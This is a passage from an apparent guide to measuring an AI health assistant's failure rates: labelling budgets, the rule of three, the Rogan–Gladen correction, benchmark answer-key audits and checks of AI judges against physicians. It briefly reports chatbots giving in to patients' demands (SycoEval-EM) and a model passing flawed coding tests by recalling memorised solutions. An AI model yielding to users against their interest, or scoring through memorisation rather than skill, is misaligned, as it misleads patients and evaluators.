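
Three labels on each of 1,000 items: √(0.03 / 1,000 + 0.15 / 3,000) = 0.0089

The second term is the same in both cases because the total number of labels is the same. When estimating an average, one label per item is therefore always best if obtaining new items takes no work. If preparing an item takes as much work as c labels, the best number of labels per item is √(c × σ²_residual / σ²_item). For example, looking up a user's medical history might take as long as giving two labels, in which case about three labels per reply would be best.

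*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that the best way to find the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers with a fixed budget of noisy labels is to label each item once and use more items. Suppose one classifier is 10 percentage points more accurate than the other. If each label is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, the measured gap is 6 points with single labels and 7.9 points with majority votes of three. But with three labels per item, the same budget covers only a third as many items, which makes the random error about 1.7 times as large. The error grows more than the gap does, so single labels identify the better classifier more reliably.

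These results concern random error. If raters lean towards "acceptable", labelling more items makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased. Correcting the bias requires knowing the raters' error rates.

### Why studies reach opposite conclusions

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) supports using more items. For the same number of ratings, translation studies that rated each document once consistently gave more stable system rankings than studies that rated half as many documents twice. A ranking counted as stable if every statistically significant difference in one study pointed the same way in another. The paper simulated these studies by drawing subsets of ratings from a larger dataset, in which professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three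 raters for every document.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They fitted a simulation to ratings of toxic and offensive posts, created one artificial model that matched the human responses and another that was slightly worse, and tested how easily a study could detect the difference. With a fixed total number of labels, collecting as many as 100 per item could help. Even with 1,000 items, a study needed at least 25 raters per item to detect the difference by mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's score for an item and the average human score for it.

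Much of this conflict comes from the metrics. Riley and colleagues averaged each system's scores over all documents, so one rater's harsh score could cancel another's lenient one. Absolute errors can't cancel because they are never negative. For example, one model might correctly predict that 30% of people would call each reply in a large set disrespectful, while another wrongly predicts 0%. With one label per reply, the measured share is always either 0% or 100%, so the wrong model scores better, with an average error of 0.30 against the correct model's 0.42. With 100 labels per reply, the correct model's error falls to about 0.04 while the other's stays at 0.30.

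Homan and colleagues' own results support this explanation. When they only counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, more items helped more than more labels did. *Forest vs Tree* provides a further test because it changes the metric within one simulation. The table shows the smallest total, among those tested, that could reliably separate two artificial models, and the number of labels per item that worked best at that total:

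| Ratings used for the simulation | Metric: match with the majority label | Metric: match with the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social-media comments | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 500 labels, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness across 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 labels, 2 per item | 1,000 labels, 140 per item |

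One exception to this pattern is a dataset of job-related tweets with 12 categories, where 100 labels per item worked best even for matching the majority label. The best number of labels per item also depends on the statistical method. The table is based on significance tests, but at the same totals, confidence intervals for the distribution metric were narrowest with only five to seven labels per item.

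The metric is unlikely to explain the whole conflict. Riley and colleagues compared only one rating with two, and their raters were experienced professionals. In the simulations by Homan and Pandita, each artificial model also gave K answers per item, so raising K improved the measurement of both the models and the people. Pandita and colleagues have not tested their advice on newly collected data. Their smallest budgets also cover very few items, since 500 labels at 80 per item is enough for only about six conversations. That may be enough to distinguish two artificial models, but six health questions could not represent everything people ask an assistant, let alone reveal a danger that occurs once in a hundred replies.

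### When the same raters label many items

The simulations above treat every label as coming from a new person, but most raters label many items and bring the same habits to each. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, therefore resampled real raters and kept each person's labels together across items. This made differences between models harder to detect. For mean absolute error on DICES, the best number of labels per item rose from 40 to 100, the largest number they tried. On the toxicity ratings, it rose from 9 to 20, and the total needed rose from 500 to 1,000 labels. For matching the majority label on the toxicity ratings, the total rose from 500 to 2,500, although one label per item remained best.

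In the DICES simulation, the same raters judged every item, so more labels per item also meant more raters, and the simulation can't show which of the two helped. The number of raters separately affects the precision of an average score. If R raters share the work equally, their differences in strictness add a third term to the variance, σ²_rater / R. Suppose σ²_rater is 0.002, so that raters' average scores typically differ from the overall average by about 0.045. With ten raters, the standard error for one label on each of 3,000 items rises from 0.0077 to 0.016. Three labels on each of 1,000 items give 0.017, so choosing between more items and more labels per item now makes little difference. With 50 raters and one label on each of 3,000 items, the standard error is 0.010.

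Comparisons between versions of the assistant can avoid much of this problem. Riley and colleagues found that rankings were much more stable when one rater judged all the systems' translations of the same document. For English–German, stability roughly doubled compared with unrestricted assignment. The health company could have one person judge both versions' replies to each question, so that a strict rater marks both down alike.

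### Spending labels unevenly

The company can stop collecting labels for a reply once a model such as Dawid and Skene's gives one answer a high enough probability, and use the remaining labels on other replies. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) tested this idea with simulated labellers and a budget of 15,000 labels. The method covered about 50% more examples than an alternative in one comparison and 23% more in another.

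Each extra label on an item usually helps less than the one before. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) predicted one annotator's label from other annotators' labels on the same item, using three collections of conversations labelled for emotion. The second label improved the prediction only about a third as much as the first. The gain varied widely between collections, so the company would need to measure it on its own replies.

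Confidence thresholds are risky when failures are rare. If 4% of replies are unsafe and the error rates are those used above, a reply with one "acceptable" label has less than a 1% chance of being unsafe. A company that stopped collecting labels at that point would be 99% confident that each reply it passed was safe, but would miss 8 of the 40 unsafe replies in every 1,000.

To estimate its average danger score with 3,000 labels, the company might label 2,500 replies once and collect two more labels for a random 250 of them. Ignoring differences between raters, the standard error based on the first labels alone would be 0.0085, compared with 0.0077 if the company labelled 3,000 replies once each. In exchange for the slightly larger error, the company could measure how much its raters agree and see which kinds of reply they disagree on.

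## Estimating failure rates from imperfect labels

Suppose the company fixes its assistant's most common faults, and physicians then find only 5 unsafe replies in a new random sample of 1,000. The measured failure rate is 0.5%. The rate among all the assistant's replies may differ, because the sample may be unrepresentative by chance and some labels may be wrong.

### Sampling error and the rule of three

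Assume for now that every label is right. If a share p̂ of n random replies is unsafe, the standard error is:

√(p̂(1 − p̂) / n) = √(0.005 × 0.995 / 1,000) = 0.22%

The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 0.06% to 0.94%. It works badly when failures are rare. With one unsafe reply in the sample, it would run from −0.1% to 0.3%. With none it would have no width at all, as if 1,000 good replies proved that the assistant never fails. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate p that could easily have produced the observed share:

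|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 5 unsafe replies in 1,000, it runs from 0.2% to 1.2%.

A sample without any failures allows a simpler calculation. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent replies contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If raters find no failures in 1,000 replies, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, because any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such samples. Statisticians call this the rule of three, since the bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read about a complication rate of zero or who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. They state it for samples of more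 than 30 patients.

Strict safety limits require large samples. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 replies are unsafe, the company needs to check about 30,000 replies and find no failures. At five minutes each, that takes 2,500 hours and costs $375,000 at the $150 an hour assumed earlier for physicians. If the company finds one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7 / n, and it needs about 47,000 replies in total.

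The rule also assumes that raters would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical studies, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before reporting none. If raters catch only 80% of unsafe replies, the bound after 1,000 replies without a flag is 0.37%, not 0.3%.

Using an upper bound as a best guess can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the old version of the assistant has a long record with a failure rate of 0.1%, and the new version has produced 1,000 clean replies. A manager who uses the upper bound of 0.3% as the new version's failure rate will keep the old one, although the clean sample is evidence in favour of the new one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends Bayesian analysis, which starts with a prior describing how likely each rate seemed beforehand and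 updates it with the data. The choice of prior matters a great deal when there are no failures. Statisticians commonly express ignorance with the uniform prior or the Jeffreys prior, which give expected failure rates of 0.10% and 0.05% respectively after 1,000 clean replies. The paper recommends a prior based on real knowledge, which here could come from earlier versions of the assistant.

### Oversampling risky replies

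A random sample wastes most of its labels on replies that are obviously fine. The company can label more of the risky ones, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose the assistant wrote 100,000 replies last month and an automatic risk score puts 5,000 of them in a high-risk group. The company labels 1,000 random replies from each group:

| Group | Replies | Labelled | Found unsafe | Replies each label stands for | Estimated unsafe |
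|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 5,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Rest | 95,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 95 | 95 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 81 | | 495 |

Weighting each unsafe reply by the number of replies it represents gives an estimated failure rate of 0.495%, whereas dividing 81 by 2,000 would give 4%. The reweighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for a plain random sample of 2,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the low-risk group, where a single unsafe reply accounts for almost a fifth of the estimate.

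*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing site, that estimates each day what share of views went to content that broke a given rule. A post's chance of being selected for labelling rises with its views and its risk score, and a small minimum gives every viewed post some chance. Across three policy areas, this made the share of violations among labelled posts 6 to 11 times as high as sampling by views alone.

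The risk score only affects which posts get labels, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the score in a simulation, the interval became 63% wider, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate. Relying too heavily on the score can also reduce precision. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because the few low-scoring posts in the sample each represented a huge number of others.

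### When false alarms outnumber failures

Now suppose the labels are imperfect. The true failure rate is 0.5%, and lay raters with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98 label 100,000 random replies:

| | Truly unsafe | Truly acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 1,990 | 2,390 |
| Passed | 100 | 97,510 | 97,610 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The company would report a failure rate of 2.39%, nearly five times the true rate, and only one in six flagged outputs would be an actual failure. The large sample would make this wrong estimate look precise, with a 95% interval of 2.3% to 2.5%.

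The false alarms also hide improvement. If a fix halved the true rate to 0.25%, the measured rate would fall only from 2.39% to 2.2%, a reduction of about 8%.

False alarms outnumber misses by about 20 to one here, compared with about two to one in the earlier two-by-two table, because unsafe replies are much rarer. Missing every unsafe reply would lower the measured rate by only half a percentage point. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and raters wrongly flag 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are wrong. They therefore tune Pinterest's automatic labeller mainly to avoid false alarms, and distrust a sudden rise in the measured rate until experts have checked the flags that affect it most.

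With a specificity of 0.999, the raters in the example would flag almost exactly 0.5% of replies. This would match the true rate only by luck, because the roughly 100 acceptable replies they wrongly flagged would offset the 100 unsafe ones they still missed.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the company knows its raters' error rates, it can work backwards from the measured rate to the true one. The method comes from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on medical screening tests. Let θ be the true failure rate and p the share of replies that raters flag. Flags come from unsafe replies that raters catch and from acceptable ones that they wrongly flag:

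p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms with θ gives:

p = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the raters above, θ = (0.0239 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0039 / 0.78 = 0.5%, which is the true rate. If raters flag unsafe and acceptable replies at the same rate, the denominator is zero and their labels contain no information about how many replies are unsafe. Researchers also apply this correction to AI judges, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that it becomes unstable as the denominator gets small.

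The correction works well for common failures. In the earlier two-by-two table, the single rater flagged 12.5% of replies, and the formula recovers the panel's 10%. Misjudging that rater's specificity by half a point in either direction would give 9.4% or 10.6%, which is close enough for most decisions. The same mistake about the raters of the rare failures is far more serious:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected failure rate |
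|---|---|
| 0.975 | −0.14% |
| 0.980 | 0.50% |
| 0.985 | 1.13% |

The formula can give a negative failure rate, which is impossible. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that this happens when no true rate could have produced the observed share with the assumed error rates. Rounding the result up to zero would hide the bad assumption and make the assistant look perfect. The formula also doesn't help when raters flag nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an automatic check found no defects, and points out that no reweighting of that result could recover the true rate.

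In practice the company has to estimate specificity from replies whose correct labels it knows, and this adds uncertainty of its own. Edwards and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate when the main sample has n replies, and the company has measured its raters on m unsafe and r acceptable ones:

variance = [p(1 − p) / n + θ² × sens(1 − sens) / m + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec) / r] / (sens + spec − 1)²

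Suppose n is 10,000, m is 100 and r is 1,000. The standard error is then 0.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval for a failure rate of 0.5% runs from −0.7% to 1.7%. Nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from the last term, the uncertainty about specificity. If physicians judged 1,000 random replies themselves, the standard error would be 0.22 points, so the company would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the 10,000 lay labels.

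More validation data would help, but reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take at least 32,000 acceptable replies with known labels, no matter how many replies the raters judged. If physicians judged 32,000 random replies, their labels alone would give the failure rate to within about 0.08 points. Labels cannot be used to measure rare failures when their error rate is poorly known and larger than the failure rate.

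Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The validation study for the test included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the survey provides little information about how common HIV was in this group.

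A better-known case is a 2020 survey of coronavirus infection in Santa Clara County, California. A Stanford team tested 3,330 people, and 1.5% were positive. The team estimated that the test's specificity was between 98.1% and 100%. At 98.1%, about 63 people would have tested positive even if nobody had been infected, more than the roughly 50 who did. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) compares the team's interval for the infection rate, 0.7% to 1.8%, with one of 0.3% to 2.4%. Most of the extra width comes from allowing the test's accuracy to vary between laboratories. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, recommend modelling this variation. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise the common practice of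 treating a test's accuracy as known exactly.

Raters' accuracy also depends on the replies they see. If the company measured specificity on simple replies, its raters will raise more false alarms in real traffic than the correction allows for. Pinterest avoids this by drawing its validation items with the same sampling method as the main sample. It normally publishes the uncorrected rate, and applies the correction when the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. The false-alarm rate for the health company's raters is more than four-fifths of the measured rate.

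### Checking every flag and a sample of passes

The company can avoid most of this difficulty by sending physicians every flagged reply and a random sample of the replies that passed, as in the earlier scheme. Suppose lay raters label 10,000 replies and flag 239. Physicians reread the 239 and confirm 40, which removes the false alarms, so the company doesn't need to know the lay raters' specificity.

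The raters also passed 9,761 replies, of which about 10 are unsafe. To estimate that number, physicians read a random sample of 1,000 passed replies. If they find one unsafe reply, it represents about 10 among all the passes, and the estimated failure rate is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. They have a 36% chance of finding none. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the passes, or 29 replies, could then still be unsafe, and the failure rate in these 10,000 replies would be between 0.4% and about 0.7%. That range is much narrower than the one the correction gave, although physicians have read only 1,239 replies.

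Physicians make mistakes too. Wrongly confirming 2% of the 199 false flags would add only four failures to the count. But if physicians wrongly flag 0.5% of the 1,000 passes they read, the five false alarms each stand for about 10 replies, and the estimated failure rate doubles. A second physician should therefore check any pass that the first one flags. Neither check helps with dangers that physicians don't recognise.

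*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) takes a similar approach to finding police crash reports that mention pregnancy or harm to a fetus. It concludes that when only about one report in a thousand is a real case, the corrected count would be meaningless unless specificity were almost perfect. The researchers therefore reviewed every report the classifier marked positive or borderline, and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction only to reports that an earlier filter had selected, 78% of which were real cases. The correction is stable among these reports, but it can't recover cases the filter missed.

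### What audits of answer keys and tests have found

The same kind of error affects benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare AI models. A wrong answer key or a faulty test mislabels the output of every model evaluated on the benchmark.

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks that METR's maintainers examined, was supposed to be free of such faults. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks before it chose the 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and faulty tasks are more likely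 to be among those. The audit does show that at least 16% of the 500 tasks are faulty.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task's tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task's tests covered three problems that the original programmer had fixed at once, but its description mentioned only one of them.

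OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't. Faulty tests can therefore reward memorization over skill, because a model can meet the unstated requirements by reproducing the original solution.

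OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27% of the benchmark). Five engineers per task, working separately from the agents, judged 249 broken (34%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Reviewers checked only the flagged tasks, so they could not have found broken tasks that the filter missed.

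Engineers judged the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks to be tests that let incomplete solutions pass, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published neither audit's verdicts on individual tasks, so others can't recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with a record of such checks.

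Correcting a benchmark can raise models' scores substantially without changing their ranking. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects. They confirmed 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 (some only in the explanation that accompanies the answer), and could not settle the other 689. Models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had changed. GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% on those questions. The seven models in the main results stayed in essentially the same order. The gains may be overstated, because the auditors used answers from leading AI models to help find errors, which may have favoured corrections that such models agree with.

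Rankings are more likely to change when the errors go mostly in one direction. POPE is a benchmark that asks AI models whether a given object appears in a photograph. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel its 500 photographs. Of the questions with "yes" as the official answer, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. Only 1.7% of the "no" answers were wrong, and 4.3% were ambiguous. After they corrected the errors and removed the ambiguous questions, the ranking of 17 models by F1 changed considerably:

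| Model | Answered "yes" (original benchmark) | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54% | 1 | 10 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46% | 3 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 44% | 12 | 2 |

The wrong "yes" labels had raised the scores of models that readily claim to see things, which is the fault POPE is meant to detect. The original scores were also so close, with less than 1.5 points between first and twelfth place, that small corrections changed the ranking.

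### Why flaws matter more as models improve

A few wrong answers in a key make little difference while models are weak. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, and a model that answers one of those questions correctly always loses the point:

| Questions the model truly gets right | Measured score | Share of recorded failures that are the key's fault |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 7% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% |
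| 99% | 94% | 83% |

As a model improves, it makes fewer mistakes, but the number of wrong answers in the key stays the same. This makes progress hard to see. When a model halves its true error rate from 2% to 1%, its recorded failure rate falls only from 6.9% to about 6%.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) examined 15 older benchmarks on which models already scored well. On most of them, faulty questions or labels caused more than half of the recorded failures. One question stated that someone had 14 bags of cookies and asked how many bags there were, and the official answer was 2. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the faults from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second-highest.

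Vendrow and colleagues found, however, that some of the failures remaining after the corrections were real mistakes on simple questions. Most models they tested in early 2025 misread a sentence about stirring coffee with a pen and answered that the pen, not the coffee, had got full of ink. Developers who dismissed the last few per cent as noise would have missed such errors.

Statistics can help reviewers decide which questions to recheck. Truong and colleagues flag questions with unusual response patterns, such as those that strong models tend to get wrong and weak ones right. When experts checked the flagged questions in nine benchmarks, up to 84% had clear flaws. The health company could likewise recheck any hidden test item that its best raters miss more often than its worst. This method assumes that all the items test the same skill, so an item that needs specialist knowledge may look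 faulty when it isn't.

Many of these audits start from failures. Vendrow and colleagues, for example, inspected only questions that at least one model got wrong, and they point out that this misses any faulty question on which every model agrees with the key. An audit like this mostly removes errors that counted against the models, so it tends to raise their scores. To find errors in the models' favour, reviewers also have to check a random sample of the answers that passed.

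## Checking AI judges against human raters

Physicians can't reread thousands of replies for every new version of the assistant, so the company will probably leave most of the routine scoring to an AI judge. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI-written medical answers in Google's search results, GPT-4.1 checked 3,474 answers against a total of 41,180 criteria. At one minute per criterion, physicians would have needed about 686 hours, or about $103,000 at the $150 an hour assumed earlier.

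Physicians still have to decide what an AI judge looks for, because the judge can apply a rubric that doesn't suit the patients. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan, where medicines, emergency numbers and insurance differ from those in the original rubrics. An AI model drafted the changes, and specialists accepted its version of 81% of the criteria. An AI judge then scored the same replies with the adapted rubric and with a plain translation of the original. Its verdicts differed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when it repeated its grading with the same rubric. The ranking of 18 models stayed broadly the same, so a leaderboard would not have revealed these differences.

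The company also needs human labels to measure the judge's errors, and has to repeat the measurement when the judge or the assistant changes. In *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), two AI judges graded the same answers to HealthBench's questions. The model that wrote the answers scored 59.9% with one judge and 69.3% with the other. A company that switched judges between releases could mistake such a difference for an improvement in its assistant.

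### Testing the judge on a labelled sample

To test its judge, the company draws a random sample of replies and has at least three physicians label each one without seeing the judge's verdict. If unsafe replies are rare, it adds more replies that the judge flagged and reweights the results. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics checked an AI model's answers to 159 questions. The physicians and the AI grader each worked without seeing the others' verdicts.

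The company should compare the judge with individual physicians as well as with their consensus, because physicians don't match the consensus perfectly either. When it compares a physician with the consensus, it has to leave out that physician's own vote. Suppose three physicians and an AI judge are each right on 80% of replies, and their errors are independent. Each physician agrees with the majority of the three on 84% of replies, but the judge agrees with it on only 74%, because only the physicians' votes count toward the majority.

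*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* avoids this by scoring each physician against the other two, with a fourth physician settling any split. It uses macro-F1, the average of the F1 for criteria marked "met" and the F1 for those marked "not met". The grader was acceptable if its score reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% interval included the physicians' mean score. The second condition is easier to meet with a small sample because the interval is wider.

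An AI judge's results can depend on which human ratings it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which AI judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of items. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that four AI judges were all more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on 50 items, but the evidence of leniency was weaker when the judges were compared with the other clinician.

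Results also need to be reported separately for each class. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tests whether chatbots give in to patients' demands. Its panel of three AI judges agreed almost perfectly with two physicians about when a chatbot had given in (kappas of 0.96 and 0.94). But the panel's majority vote never recorded a rarer outcome, avoidance, because only one judge labelled any conversations that way and the other two always outvoted it. That judge's rate, 7.4% of conversations, was within the range of the physicians' rates.

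Safety may be one of the hardest qualities to judge. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had clinicians and an AI judge compare pairs of medical answers on five criteria. For safety, the judge's kappa with individual clinicians was 0.20, compared with 0.31 between clinicians. For clinical soundness, the figures were 0.48 and 0.51. So a judge may agree with clinicians nearly as well as they agree with each other on most criteria, but less well on the one the health company cares about most.

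### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with individual raters into a yes-or-no decision about whether an AI judge can replace them. The health company would carry out the test like this:

1. At least three physicians and the judge label the same 50 to 100 replies.
2. The company sets physician A aside. For each reply, it calculates the share of the other physicians who chose A's label and the share who chose the judge's.
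3. It counts how often the judge's share was at least as high as A's, and how often A's was at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both.
4. It subtracts an allowance from A's figure because AI labels are cheaper. The original experiments used 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. A paired t-test then shows whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than what remains.
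5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for every other physician and corrects for the number of tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the physicians.

Suppose that on 100 replies the judge matches the other physicians better than A does on 6, worse on 16 and equally well on 78. The judge then does at least as well as A on 84% of replies, and A does at least as well as the judge on 94%. The allowance lowers A's figure to 74%, so the judge wins. If the results were the same for all three physicians, the judge would pass even though each physician matched their colleagues better than it did. Passing therefore means that the judge is good enough for its price, provided the allowance is reasonable.

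The standard test is also unsuitable when unsafe replies are rare. If 4 of 100 replies are unsafe and the physicians agree on all 100, a judge that marks every reply acceptable scores 96% against each physician's 100%. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge passes easily even though it misses all four unsafe replies. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced labels. The company should also set a minimum sensitivity, which is the share of unsafe replies the judge must catch.

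The test shows why raw accuracy isn't enough to tell how an AI judge compares with human raters. In the experiments for *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4o was 63% accurate at assessing the emotional support that AI models gave to queer young people, and it won against three of the four experts. When choosing between two chatbot conversations, it was 68% accurate but won against none of the three experts.

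All the raters have to label the same items, which is impractical in many crowdsourcing projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The method draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on many resamples of the data. By default, a judge passes if it is clear that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%. The researchers tested 18 AI judges on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough for the test. The researchers recommend it only if human agreement is at least 0.2, because otherwise there is little shared judgement to preserve. Neither test can expose a mistake that the judge shares with the human raters, such as trusting a confident tone.

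### "As good as a physician" on HealthBench

HealthBench's usual grader, GPT-4.1, has a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians' labels, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. *Does the Citation Matter?* reports 0.707 from a repeat of the check on 3,000 cases. A grader that marked every criterion "met" would score about 0.44. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues scored each physician in the same data against the others who judged the same case, and the physicians scored 0.672. Gemma-4-31B, the AI judge used for *MeditronFO*, scored 0.698.

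By these figures, GPT-4.1 matches a physician's label about as well as another physician does, and perhaps slightly better. They don't show that it knows as much medicine. In the earlier example where 13% of physicians dissent on every case, one physician matches another 77% of the time, but a grader that always gives the majority's answer matches 87% of individual labels. That grader scores higher because it never departs from the majority, so it would also repeat any mistake that most physicians make.

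The check also covered only HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation. A grader may treat the two kinds differently. Gemma-4-31B gave one model a score 6.4 points lower than GPT-4.1's published score on the consensus criteria, but 6.9 points higher on the full test. Two graders with the same macro-F1 can also make different errors, since one may miss dangers while the other raises false alarms.

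### Combining many AI scores with a few human labels

Even an imperfect judge can make an estimate more precise if the company knows how far its scores are off on average. Prediction-powered inference measures this on a small sample that people have labelled too, then subtracts it from the judge's result on a large one. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the estimator as:

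estimate = judge's rate on the large sample − (judge's rate − human rate on the small sample)

Suppose the AI judge makes the same errors as the single rater in the earlier two-by-two table. On 1,000 random replies, physicians find 10% unsafe and the judge flags 12.5%. On another 10,000 that only the judge has rated, it flags 13%. The estimated unsafe rate is 13% − (12.5% − 10%) = 10.5%.

A tuned version adjusts how much the judge counts:

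estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the small sample)

With λ = 1 this equals the first formula, and with λ = 0 it does not use the judge. Here, a λ of about 0.56 minimises the variance. The table also includes the Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

| Method | Estimated unsafe rate | Standard error (percentage points) |
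|---|---|---|
| Physicians' 1,000 labels alone | 10.0% | 0.95 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.5% | 0.87 |
| Tuned version | 10.3% | 0.72 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 10.7% | 1.11 |

The tuned version is as precise as about 1,700 physician labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than using the physician labels without the judge, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (0.75 here), which magnifies the random error. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples if the human-labelled replies are a random sample of all the replies. The difference shrinks as the judge improves. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, the standard errors would be 0.48 for prediction-powered inference and 0.51 for the Rogan–Gladen correction.

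Failure rates remain hard to estimate when failures are rare. In the earlier example with a true failure rate of 0.5%, physicians' labels for 1,000 replies gave a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. With an AI judge as accurate as the lay raters in that example, the plain version raises the standard error to 0.48, and the tuned version lowers it only to 0.21.

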